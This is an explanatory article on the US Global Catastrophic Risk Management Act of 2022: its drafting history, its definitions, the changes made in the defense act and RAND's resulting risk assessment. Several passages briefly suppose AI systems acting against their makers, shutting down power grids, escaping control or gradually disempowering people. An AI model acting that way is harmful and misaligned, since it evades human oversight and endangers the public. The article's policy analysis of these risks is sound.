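# The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022: Legislative History and Provisions

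## The 2022 bill, its definitions and its supporters

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a United States law on disasters large enough to damage human civilization. It requires the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess these dangers, report on them to Congress at least every ten years, and plan how civilians would survive a catastrophe in the United States. FEMA is the agency within DHS that coordinates federal help when a disaster exceeds what states and localities can handle. The law took effect on December 23, 2022, as a small part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law.

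Senators Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the bill, S. 4488, on June 23, 2022. They led the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees DHS. Peters was its chairman, and Portman was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In their press releases, they called the bill the Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation Act, and at least one supporter called it the Preparedness Act.

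### The bill as introduced

The bill assigned most of its duties to the President. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days of enactment. Sixteen groups of officials would have had seats on it, including the national security adviser, the intelligence agencies, NASA, the US Geological Survey and the Federal Reserve. A senior representative of the President and FEMA's deputy administrator for resilience would have co-chaired it.

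The bill would have required the President, with the committee's support, to send Congress a risk report within one year. The report had to include experts' numerical estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately, and similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats where feasible and credible. It also had to list every potential threat, however unlikely, forecast whether the overall risk would rise or fall, review the warning systems for particular threats, and explain what had limited the assessment. The President had to consult outside experts regularly and submit the report in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed.

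A second report, on continuity planning, would have been due 180 days after the first. Continuity plans keep the government and its essential functions running through a disaster. The President would have had to judge whether the existing plans would still work in the catastrophes covered by the risk report, and to propose a budget for any that would not.

The other half of the bill concerned civilians. It gave the President a year from enactment to produce a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs after a catastrophe, assuming that much of the country's infrastructure was not working and that neither state governments nor the military could do much to help. An implementation plan was due 90 days after the strategy, a national exercise led by DHS within a year of the plan, and a final report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Under these deadlines, the final report could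 have come as late as about three years and three months after enactment.

On July 13, 2022, Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Keeping Everyone Safe and Securing Lives by Emergency Readiness Act* (2022), or KESSLER Act, which contains nearly the same strategy, plan and exercise as the civilian half of S. 4488. It includes no risk assessment and does not mention human extinction. Its findings are about adversaries who attack critical infrastructure, and about the weaknesses that arise when one sector's computer systems depend on another's. Padilla then joined Portman in offering the committee's rewrite of S. 4488 on August 3, and Cornyn became a cosponsor three days later. So the bill had at least two constituencies, one worried about civilization and the other about the power grid, and the law's definitions reflect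 both.

### The definitions

The bill depends mostly on four defined terms. The table compares their June 2022 wording with the enacted wording, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code.

| Term | Bill as introduced | Act |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk | The risk of events serious enough "to significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale" | The risk of events serious enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" |
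| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats | Threats that could cause "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale" or could "lead to human extinction" | Threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" |
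| Catastrophic incident | An incident, human or natural in origin, in which "multiple levels of United States critical infrastructure are destroyed, damaged or interrupted" badly enough to endanger civilians | A natural or man-made disaster with "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or disruption" severely affecting people, infrastructure, the economy, government functions or the like "in an area" |

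The third definition ends with the same examples in both versions: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, abrupt climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

The definitions changed at two different times. In August, the committee rewrote "existential risk" and "catastrophic incident" with technical drafting help from federal agencies. The new definition of a catastrophic incident closely follows one that Congress gave FEMA in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, so this change mostly brought the bill into line with the vocabulary emergency managers use. The committee left the other two definitions unchanged. The version it reported, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), still contains "destroy" and "human extinction", but both were gone by the time the Act became law. The committee's report, dated December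 13, ten days before enactment, still describes the older wording and gives no reason for the later change.

The deletions made very little logical difference to the definitions of global catastrophic risk and of threats. An event that destroys civilization or kills everybody also significantly harms civilization, so the new definitions still cover everything the old ones did. The deletions did weaken the emphasis on the worst outcomes, because the words that distinguish them from less severe ones now appear only in the definition of existential risk.

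The added term "critical infrastructure" comes from a 2001 statute, which defines it as systems and assets so vital to the United States that their loss would cripple its security, economy or public health. A purely American disaster could now count as a global catastrophic threat, because a threat could qualify by destroying such infrastructure and the definition of threats no longer included the words "at the global scale". The Act still requires a global catastrophic risk to be global in scale.

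"Existential risk" also has a narrower meaning in the Act than in much of the philosophical literature, where it often includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. The Act would class such a collapse only as a global catastrophic risk. The remaining edits are small. The Act adds sanitation and health services to the list of "basic needs" and no longer defines the interagency committee, because it gives the committee's work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator.

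### A hurricane, a supervolcano and an AI system

Hurricane Maria, which knocked out nearly all of Puerto Rico's electricity in 2017, would have been a catastrophic incident under both the bill's definition and the Act's. It fits the Act's more easily, because severe disruption in one area is enough. It was plainly not a global catastrophic risk. Whether a storm like it is a "global catastrophic and existential threat" is less clear. Read literally, the Act would include it, since a hurricane can destroy critical infrastructure. But every example Congress listed is a danger to much of the world, and the term itself begins with "global". The narrower reading therefore seems better, though the text allows both.

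The list explicitly includes supervolcanoes. An eruption that cooled the planet and ruined harvests on several continents would be a global catastrophic risk under both versions. It would also be an existential risk, but only if it could end in extinction. The Act's phrase "potential for an outcome" makes this depend more on whether extinction is possible than on how likely it is. Under the bill, an eruption in Indonesia would have been a catastrophic incident only if it disabled infrastructure in the United States, a limit that the Act's definition does not include.

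If an AI system shut down power grids and payment networks in dozens of countries, the disaster would be man-made, because people built the system, and it would meet all the definitions except perhaps that of existential risk. This would be true whether or not somebody ordered the attack. The examples in the law include "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies", and an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes is a fair example of an accident arising from development. Slower harm fits the definition of global catastrophic risk less well, because that definition depends on "events or incidents". If AI systems gradually took over decisions until people could no longer correct them, there might be no single moment to call a disaster.

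### Artificial intelligence in the text and around it

The Act does not contain the words "artificial intelligence," but some readers have described it as covering AI. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, an organization that works on global risks in Spanish-speaking countries, put AI and engineered pandemics in parentheses after "emerging technologies" in its summary of the law. When a reader asked, it confirmed that these were only examples of what the phrase might include. The policy scholar Roger Pielke went further in *Global Existential Risks*, listing AI first among six areas that he said Congress had asked DHS to assess.

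The sponsors' publications support this reading well. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' press release introducing the bill, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, presented it as a way to counter the risk of AI "being abused in ways that may pose a catastrophic risk". The committee's formal report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), also gives AI as its example of a technology that people might abuse.

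In the summer of 2022, people who follow AI safety argued on online forums about the word "abused". One reader wondered whether the sponsors meant only misuse, where a person directs an AI system to do harm, or also misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers never intended. Another pointed to a different release, which used the phrase "AI systems gone awry", and took this to include misalignment. A third would have been very surprised if senators were thinking of the most pessimistic version of misalignment, in which a superintelligent system escapes control and kills everyone. The reply was that government papers on catastrophic risk tend to cite writers such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, whose views are not far from that.

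The sponsors' statements do not settle the matter. The phrase "AI systems gone awry" also appears in *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, the release that the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs issued after its vote. There Portman warned of "runaway uses of emerging technology like artificial intelligence", which could support either reading, because "runaway" suggests a loss of control and "uses" suggests a human user.

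Portman knew the subject better than most senators, having founded the Senate AI Caucus with Martin Heinrich in 2019. In *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, a year after the Act passed, Portman (2023) wrote mostly about promoting AI innovation, steering it toward productive uses and competing with China. He discussed harms more briefly, covering disinformation, training for military staff and Chinese acquisition of American research. He warned against a single regulator for all algorithms, but allowed that Congress might need structures to manage "novel risks from the most advanced AI systems". His statement is consistent with concern about both accidents and misuse, with more attention to misuse. The sponsors' emphasis hardly matters for the law itself, because its text includes "accidental" threats.

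### The case for the bill

The sponsors used COVID-19 to argue for the bill. In the press release after the committee vote, Portman said the pandemic proved that there are "deadly risks over the horizon for which we are not prepared". Peters argued that unlikely threats are also hard to foresee, so the government should have a plan before it knows which ones will occur. The committee's report made the same point, citing *Global Trends 2040*, a long-range forecast from the National Intelligence Council. The council's analysts considered rare disasters expensive to prepare for but thought that advance strategies could provide some resilience.

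COVID-19 is an imperfect example, because pandemics had been foreseen and an agency was already responsible for them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and Under Secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a former Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, acknowledged this in an opinion article for the defense news site Breaking Defense. Carson and Rogers (2022) noted that the Department of Health and Human Services already had a mandate to prepare for pandemics worse than COVID-19, just as NASA tracked asteroids and the State Department worked on weapons of mass destruction. But they found that nobody had compared these efforts. Each agency had its own priorities, resources and sense of urgency, and nobody had produced a single assessment of global catastrophic risk for the whole government.

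This argument for the bill is better than the pandemic alone, since the risk report was meant to compare threats. It is weaker as a promise of results, because even if a common assessment showed that one danger gets too little money, Congress and the agencies would still have to change the funding.

Carson and Rogers put almost as much weight on continuity planning, which they called the "last line of defense" for constitutional government. They thought planners could not protect the government against threats they did not understand, so the risk report had to come before the continuity review. The review no longer appears in the contents of the version printed in the Congressional Record (2022) on October 11. Carson and Rogers also mention a House companion bill from Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, and Dina Titus, a Nevada Democrat.

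The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, published its support for the bill on August 3, the day of the committee vote. In *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, Kaushik (2022) put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at more than $16 trillion, about 250 times the $65 billion that the White House estimated it would take to prevent the next pandemic. Spending $65 billion would be worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of working. However, S. 4488 authorized no funding for the program it required, and neither did the KESSLER Act, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News observed in *S 4521 Introduced* (2022). Kaushik's figures therefore support the bill only to the extent that a plan makes such spending more likely.

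Kaushik's other argument concerned technologies that do not exist yet. Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might lead to powerful bombs, and according to Kaushik, those bombs almost destroyed humanity 23 years later. An algorithm that finds cures for drug-resistant infections could also help a terrorist find viruses that evade treatment. If such dangers develop faster than governments can study them, governments have to start while the dangers still look improbable.

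### Sceptics

No opponent of the bill appears in the committee's report, the sponsors' press releases, the supporting articles of August 2022 or the forum discussions of that summer. The committee approved the bill by voice vote with ten of its fourteen members present, and its report contains no minority views. This is weak evidence of enthusiasm, because a voice vote leaves no record of who voted no and few people seem to have noticed the bill. One forum reader remarked that it had received little press coverage. Another noted, in the thread *Two US Senators have introduced a bipartisan bill specifically focused on catastrophic risk mitigation*, that Portman, the bill's lead sponsor, was retiring at the end of the term, which left him about six months to get it passed.

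The closest thing to an objection came from a forum reader, who asked how well similar interagency bodies had worked and whether another one would only add bureaucracy. The reply was that catastrophic risk has few lobbyists and few single-issue voters, so officials would be unusually free to follow expert advice. That may be so, but it also leaves few people to complain when officials miss a deadline. Kaushik anticipated the same objection and answered that the stakes were too high to take chances. That is a reason to act on these risks, but it does not show that a committee would reduce them. The bill's cost gave people little to oppose. The Congressional Budget Office expected no direct spending and a revenue effect of less than $500,000 over ten years, though it did not estimate what the agencies would need to carry out the work.

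## How the bill changed on its way into the FY2023 defense act

The full Senate never voted on S. 4488, but a reduced version became law as part of the defense act. The bill was rewritten three times in less than six months: in committee in August, in an amendment to the Senate's defense bill in October, and in the final defense act in December. The rewrites removed its interagency committee and its review of continuity plans, and moved most of the work from the White House to DHS and FEMA.

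### Two attempts in the House

By July 5, twelve days after Portman and Peters introduced S. 4488, Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, had prepared an amendment to the House's version of the defense bill. The text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117–54* (2022), copies the Senate bill almost word for word. The House passed its defense bill, H.R. 7900, on July 14, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 National Defense Authorization Act*. Green's amendment was probably not included, since another Republican introduced the same proposal as a separate bill two weeks later.

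Representatives Michael McCaul and Dina Titus introduced H.R. 8574 on July 28 (Congressional Record, 2022). The Congressional Research Service classed it as identical to the Senate bill, S. 4488. The House sent it to the Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which oversees FEMA, and to the Committee on Foreign Affairs. A day later it went to a subcommittee on emergency management, and it got no further. The House bill no longer matched the Senate bill after August 3, when the Senate committee replaced the text of S. 4488.

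### The August substitute

At the committee's meeting that day, Portman and Padilla offered a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text of a bill. The committee adopted it and approved the bill by voice vote. The committee's written report does not list Portman among the senators present, even though he had helped offer the substitute. According to the report's one-sentence description, the substitute used agencies' drafting advice, clarified definitions, added members to the interagency committee, changed the reporting and exercise requirements, and added a rule of construction (an instruction on how to read the law) that protected FEMA's existing authority over civilian emergencies. That sentence gives no reason for the changes other than the agencies' advice.

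The civilian half of the bill changed most. The June text called for a separate strategy within a year, followed by a plan for carrying it out. The substitute made the strategy an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, which sets out how agencies work together in one area of disaster preparedness. Emergency managers already use those plans, so a strategy placed there is more likely to reach the people who would need it. But the substitute also removed the strategy's deadline and the implementation plan, in which the President would have had to explain how the government would prepare organizations to mobilize, teach the public its role, and stop foreign adversaries from undermining the effort.

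The exercise requirement also became less demanding. The June version required the exercise to include state, local and tribal governments, critical infrastructure owners, and the industry groups that share threat warnings. The substitute required only an exercise within the existing national exercise program and named no participants.

The August text, by contrast, expanded the requirements on risk and continuity. The substitute required a new risk report every ten years instead of a single report. The continuity review now had to identify gaps in technology and include a plan for getting senior leaders to take part in more continuity exercises. The substitute also added the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the US Agency for International Development to the interagency committee, which raised the number of groups of officials from 16 to 18. The head of the Army Corps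 of Engineers joined the Defense Department's group.

### The KESSLER Act

Padilla had a bill of his own on the same subject. The July version of the KESSLER Act, S. 4521, differed only slightly from the civilian half of S. 4488, but some of the differences anticipate later changes to that bill:

- S. 4488 stated that the affected sectors "include" energy, water, finance and others. The KESSLER Act had "may include", and the August substitute switched to that wording.
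- The KESSLER Act allowed the President to delegate the strategy to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The October amendment to the defense bill gave the Secretary the job outright.
- The KESSLER Act made the strategy available to Congress and government agencies, while S. 4488 made it available to the public. The October amendment removed the promise of public release.

On September 20 Cornyn and Padilla introduced the KESSLER Act again in the Senate, as S. 4888. The bill replaces the free-standing strategy with an annex, in nearly the same words as the August substitute. It also mistakenly calls for the President to act "with support from the committee" without creating or defining any committee. The phrase makes sense only in S. 4488, so whoever prepared S. 4888 evidently worked from that bill or a draft of it.

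It is harder to tell from the texts alone who first wrote the shared passages. Cornyn and Padilla may have borrowed them from S. 4488, which came out 20 days before their S. 4521, but the four senators' offices could also have worked from a common draft.

### The October amendment

On October 11, Jack Reed, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, submitted an amendment to the defense bill on behalf of the act's sponsors, Peters and Portman. The amendment, SA 6464, was a large package of homeland security and government measures (Congressional Record, 2022). The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act came first, ahead of provisions on satellite cybersecurity, the safety of houses of worship, the government's electric vehicles and its use of artificial intelligence. The amendment "was ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate meant it remained available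 for later debate. The Senate never voted on it because the chamber did not pass its own version of the defense bill that year.

SA 6464 changed the bill more than the August substitute had. It removed the roles of the President and the interagency committee, and made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the risk assessment, the report and the annex. The Secretary had to consult most of the officials who would have sat on the committee. This arrangement is weaker because a committee with a White House co-chair can press a slow department in the President's name, whereas the Secretary has no power to direct the Pentagon or the Department of Energy.

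The amendment also dropped the continuity report. It removed the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Intelligence Council from the list of officials to consult, though the Secretary still had to review how well intelligence collection worked for particular threats. It also left out the requirements for an unclassified risk report and for public release of the civilian strategy. These documents might still have become public, because elsewhere in the same package the sponsors proposed an online portal for reports that Congress requires, with provisions on withholding some information.

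In a smaller edit, the civilian strategy went from having to describe "actions the President will take" to meet people's basic needs, in the August text, to "actions the Federal Government should take", in SA 6464 and the Act. A strategy could satisfy the newer wording even if it consisted entirely of recommendations.

### Passage in December

House and Senate negotiators then agreed on a single defense act and put it into H.R. 7776, a water projects bill that both chambers had already passed in different forms. The House Rules Committee took it up on December 5 and 7, according to its *Senate Amendment to H.R. 7776* (2022). The House passed the defense act on December 8 by 350 votes to 80, and the Senate passed it on December 15 by 83 to 11. President Biden signed it on December 23.

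These margins are poor evidence of support for planning against catastrophes, because few members can have based their votes on the provisions for global catastrophic risk. Those provisions take up about six pages in the official volume of statutes, in a law that authorized $847.3 billion for defense. In the House debate (Congressional Record, 2022), one supporter described a bill of nearly 4,000 pages, and Mike Rogers of Alabama (not the Mike Rogers who had written in favor of S. 4488) began his case with a 4.6 percent pay raise for the armed forces.

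The negotiators worked without a formal conference committee, the usual way of reconciling two versions of a bill. Instead of a conference report, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee submitted the *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022), published in the Congressional Record. Section 5 of the defense act gives this statement the same effect as a conference report.

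The Senate homeland security committee did not publish its report on S. 4488 until December 13, after the House had passed the final text of the defense act and two days before the Senate did. The report explains an interagency committee and a continuity review that the defense act did not contain. S. 4488 was also placed on the Senate calendar on December 13, and it died when the Congress ended. Lawyers often use committee reports to determine what Congress meant by a law. This report is a reliable guide to the August text, but it has to be checked against the Act line by line.

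### The duties in the four texts

| Duty | Introduced (June) | Reported (August text) | SA 6464 (October) | Act (December) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | President, with an interagency committee | President, with an interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Homeland Security and FEMA Administrator |
| Other officials | 16 groups on the committee | 18 groups on the committee | 18 groups to consult; no intelligence directors; Transportation added | 16 groups to coordinate with; no Federal Reserve |
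| Risk report | Once, within a year | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years | Within a year, then every ten years |
| Review of intelligence and warning systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unclassified risk report | Required | Required | No rule | No rule |
| Continuity report | Within 180 days of the risk report | Same deadline, more contents | None | None |
| Civilian strategy | Separate document, within a year, public | Annex to each operational plan, no deadline, public | Annex, no deadline, no rule on release | Annex, no deadline, no rule on release |
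| Implementation plan | Within 90 days of the strategy | None | None | None |
| Exercise | DHS leads, within a year of the plan | DHS leads, within a year of the annex | DHS leads, within a year of the annex | FEMA leads, within a year of the annex |
| Final report | President, within a year of the exercise | President, within a year of the exercise | Secretary, within a year of the exercise | Secretary with FEMA, within a year of the exercise |
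| Limits on authority | None | FEMA keeps its emergency powers | FEMA keeps its emergency powers | Same, and almost no new authority for the Secretary |

The Act has the same nine sections as SA 6464, in the same order, so the October amendment was clearly its basis. The negotiators mostly changed who does what. The October text required the Secretary to "conduct" an assessment, while the enacted text, now in the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary and the FEMA Administrator to "coordinate" one. This change matters less than the wording suggests, because the Secretary must still send Congress a report containing a detailed assessment, so one still has to be written. That report now goes to the Senate committees on homeland security and armed services and the House committees on transportation and armed services, rather than to "Congress", as in earlier versions.

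FEMA's larger role makes sense for the civilian half of the law, because FEMA would have to carry out much of the strategy and helps to run the plans that the exercise tests. FEMA is less obviously suited to comparing an asteroid impact with a nuclear war or an accident with a new technology. The Act relies on the other agencies for that, and their role is to send "senior designees".

The December text also omits the Federal Reserve from the list of officials and finance from the sectors that planners should assume might have failed. The Treasury is still on the list. The Secretary and the Administrator can invite anyone else they think appropriate, so they could still bring in the Federal Reserve or the intelligence agencies, but they are not required to.

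The continuity report is probably the most serious deletion. The other lost duties mostly supported something that survives in a weaker form, but nothing in the Act replaces the review of whether the government itself could keep working after a global catastrophe. Carson and Rogers had considered that review one of the bill's main purposes. Existing presidential policy still requires agencies to have continuity plans, but the Act omits the bill's requirement to test those plans against the dangers in the risk report and tell Congress the result.

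### Authority and money

A rule added to the last section of the Act in December limits the Secretary's new powers to coordinating the required assessments and reports and helping to prepare them. As worded in the U.S. Code, the rule leaves all of the Secretary's duties in place. The Secretary can bring agencies together and collect their contributions, but cannot use the Act to make them change their programs in response to the assessment's findings.

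The exception covers assessments and reports but does not mention the annex. The Secretary therefore apparently has no new power to carry out the new duty on the civilian strategy, and must rely on the authority that DHS and FEMA already had. That authority may well be enough for writing a plan, since FEMA has coordinated disaster planning for decades. It would be more limiting if the plan called for another department to buy supplies or for a private company to harden its equipment.

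No section of the Act authorizes funds, though in October a neighboring part of the same package, on training communities for technological hazards, had a section that did. DHS and FEMA could still pay for the assessment and the exercise from their general budgets, but that work had to compete for money with everything else those budgets cover, including recovery from hurricanes.

Nobody published an official figure for what the work would cost. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, dated November 9, covers the August text, which still put the President and the interagency committee in charge. The office found no direct spending, but that category includes only money spent without a yearly decision by Congress, as with Social Security. The cost of staff, outside experts and a national exercise would nearly all be discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year and the office did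 not estimate, so the estimate doesn't show that a good assessment would be cheap.

### Reactions to the enacted version

The forecasting site Good Judgment Open had asked the public to predict whether the bill would succeed. Its question, *Will federal legislation providing for the establishment of a US interagency committee*, closed on January 1, 2023 with the answer "No", nine days after the Act became law. That answer was correct because the Act did not establish the committee. A forecaster who rightly expected Congress to pass a law on global catastrophic risk but overlooked the rewriting would have got the question wrong.

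When Riesgos Catastróficos Globales recommended that Spanish-speaking countries consider similar laws, its announcement of the Act linked to the original June bill. A reader pointed out that Congress had passed a different version, on page 1290 of the defense act, which gave the responsibility to Homeland Security instead of the President. The difference matters to a government thinking of copying the law, because the June bill offers a model for a committee run from the head of government's office, while the Act gives the job to the ministry that handles disasters.

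The reader credited the correction to Matt Boyd of Adapt Research, a New Zealand consultancy. Boyd had written about the law on February 5, 2023, in a post titled "US takes action to avert human existential catastrophe". He was enthusiastic about the law and puzzled that so few people were discussing it. He suggested that every country could do something similar, and that the chairs of the national risk assessment committees could then meet to coordinate. The United States would have had no such chair to send, because the committee had been removed from the text in October 2022. The Secretary of Homeland Security or the FEMA Administrator could attend instead, but neither could promise much on behalf of other departments.

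## The required risk assessment and the report RAND produced

Section 7303 of the Act requires a risk assessment, and section 7304 requires a report to Congress on that assessment. DHS and FEMA asked RAND, a nonprofit policy research organization, to help with the research. RAND published its findings in October 2024, ten months after the report to Congress was due. Its assessment has good numerical estimates for volcanoes and asteroids but almost none for AI, and it omits some of what Congress asked for.

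### What the Act requires

Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the FEMA Administrator must coordinate the assessment with senior designees from 16 groups of officials. Many of these have expertise in a particular threat: NASA in asteroids, the Geological Survey in volcanoes, the Department of Energy in nuclear weapons, and the Department of Health and Human Services in pandemics. Others, such as the Treasury and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, know more about the consequences of a catastrophe than its causes. No office on the list deals only with AI. The closest is probably the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who runs the institute that writes federal guidance on managing AI risks. The Secretary must also regularly consult experts on each kind of threat and share what they say with the other agencies.

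The first report was due on December 23, 2023, and the next is due on December 23, 2033. The House Committee on Homeland Security is not one of the four committees that receive the reports.

The Act keeps most of the report contents from the June 2022 bill, including the estimate of cumulative risk from all threats over the next 30 years. The forecast of changes in risk covers ten years. The Secretary must also propose ways to improve future assessments and, where appropriate, recommend legislation to support them.

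### How RAND approached the task

RAND produced the assessment through the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), a federally funded research center that it runs for DHS. The department's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA commissioned the work. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. These are the examples in the Act, except that the report narrows "emerging technologies" to AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), and covers synthetic biology under pandemics.

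For each threat, RAND considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of what it calls human capability, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. It argued that deaths alone are a poor measure because a disaster could kill relatively few people and still bring civil society to a halt.

The RAND assessment also counts gradual harm, although the Act defines global catastrophic risk in terms of "events or incidents". Its example is AI spreading through critical infrastructure and doing damage that accumulates until civilization collapses. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of its authors, had already made a similar point at a RAND event. In RAND's newsletter *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (March 2024), he compared AI to climate change and called it a possible "slow-moving catastrophe". Counting gradual harm goes a little beyond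 the Act's definition of risk, but it makes the assessment more useful and fits the separate definition of threats, which does not mention events.

RAND's most important choice was to describe how each catastrophe might unfold, which steps scientists understand, and where people could intervene, rather than make probabilities central. For several threats, the evidence is so thin that RAND would have had little confidence in any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. The six threats also arise in such different ways that RAND thought ranking them by probability and consequence would hide more than it revealed. The report illustrates the method with a severe solar storm, which could damage the power grid. Utilities could harden their equipment beforehand or shut it down on warning, and they could stockpile transformers. Governments could store food for a long blackout.

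This is a sensible way to plan for a disaster, but it is less helpful for deciding which disaster deserves the most money. This matters because the best argument for the bill in 2022 was that nobody had compared the threats. The report's one comparison is a chart that places the threats by the geographic extent of their consequences and the quality of the evidence. A budget committee could use it to see where research is needed, but not to tell which threat is most likely to kill a billion people.

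### The six threats

| Threat | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | About 1 in 15,000 each year | Hundreds of millions to billions of deaths, mostly from lost food supply | No change |
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized devastation about every 100 years, country-sized about every 100,000, global about every 10 million | Possible human extinction | Falling for asteroids, steady for comets |
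| Pandemics | One like COVID-19 perhaps every 25 to 50 years; laboratory accidents and attacks very uncertain | Mass illness and death, with economic and social disruption | Rising |
| Climate change | Over 90% for more than 2°C of warming this century; about 1% or less for more than 4°C | Deaths, damaged ecosystems and slower growth; possibly a global catastrophe above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possible extinction | Rising, but can change quickly |
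| AI | Deeply uncertain | Worsens other catastrophes, destabilizes society and infrastructure, may disempower people | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |

The supervolcano figure comes from two kinds of evidence. Geologists date the deposits of past eruptions, but erosion and burial destroy many of them. As researchers improved their corrections for the missing deposits, their estimates of the average interval between eruptions fell from as much as 714,000 years to 17,000. Other researchers look for layers of sulfur that appear in both Greenland and Antarctic ice, and they estimate an interval of about 14,300 years. The two methods now roughly agree, and an interval of 15,000 years implies a chance of about 1 in 500 over the Act's 30-year period. The estimate of deaths is much weaker, and RAND had low confidence in it because few researchers have studied how much food the world would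 lose.

The long-run average probably overstates the danger from large asteroids over the next 30 years. Astronomers have found most of those wider than a kilometer that could hit the Earth, and none of the ones they have found threatens to do so for at least a century. Many smaller ones remain undiscovered. Comets account for less than 1 percent of the impact risk, but they are harder to detect in time. NASA tested one defense in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid to change its path.

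RAND expected natural pandemics to remain a greater danger than deliberate ones for the next decade, though the two would perhaps become roughly equal later in the century. Its report also cited much more alarming estimates without adopting them. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next hundred years, and respondents at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 2 percent for human extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100.

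In the chapter's illustration, a disease infects a quarter of the world's people and kills a tenth of those infected. About 200 million people die, which would be terrible but would probably not threaten human existence. This shows only that one scenario falls short of extinction. The chapter also includes an estimate that a plague with the same death rate as the early years of the sixth-century Justinian plague would kill 2 to 2.5 billion people in 2050, with a warning that modern medicine makes the comparison unrealistic.

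Nuclear war has the widest range of estimates. Scientists understand the weapons' direct effects well and their indirect effects less well, but the likelihood of war depends on a few leaders' decisions and can change within days.

### Why AI is harder to assess

Willis and colleagues plotted two AI risks separately: AI making other dangers worse, and a misaligned artificial general intelligence, a system with broad human-level abilities. AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. It could also destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people without meaningful control over their own affairs.

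RAND considered the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" for several reasons. None has happened, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency, as there is for volcanic eruptions. There is also little rigorous modeling, and the risk depends on what developers and users decide to do about safety. RAND thought the risk was rising, along with the other human-caused risks, but could not say by how much.

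RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* lists actions for AI that include pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to withdraw a system that causes harm. It describes response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. That conclusion seems too strong. If an AI system shut down the power grid, people would need water, food and medical care, and FEMA can plan for a long blackout without knowing its cause.

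### The RAND report compared with the Act

RAND's report lists the activities "called for by the GCRMA" that RAND undertook. The list covers most, but not all, of section 7304.

| Required content | RAND report |
|---|---|
| Cumulative 30-year risk, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences | Not on the authors' list of activities; their summary calls the overall risk rising but gives no figure |
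| Analysis of the most concerning threats, with estimates where feasible and credible | Six threats, some with numbers |
| Comprehensive list of potential threats | Not on the list of activities |
| Technical assessments and lay explanations | Yes |
| Limits of the assessment and how to overcome them | Yes |
| Ten-year forecast, qualitative and quantitative | A direction for the threats, mostly without numbers |
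| Proposals for better assessment in future | Yes |
| Recommendations for legislation, as appropriate | Not on the list of activities; none in the summary |

The missing cumulative estimate is the most serious of these gaps. The Act requires estimates of individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but the cumulative estimate has no such condition. RAND's reasons for distrusting probabilities are therefore a good defense for omitting an estimate for AI, but not for omitting the cumulative one.

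A total might not have been much use to Congress, though. A risk of 80 percent over a century, if spread evenly, would be about 38 percent over 30 years. The published estimates for nuclear war alone would therefore range from almost nothing to about 40 percent, although not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. That range is far larger than the 1 in 500 for supervolcanoes, so the total would depend mostly on which estimate for nuclear war the report used. The report could still have included the range and explained it. Congress evidently expected difficulty, because the Act also requires the Secretary to explain what limits the cumulative assessment.

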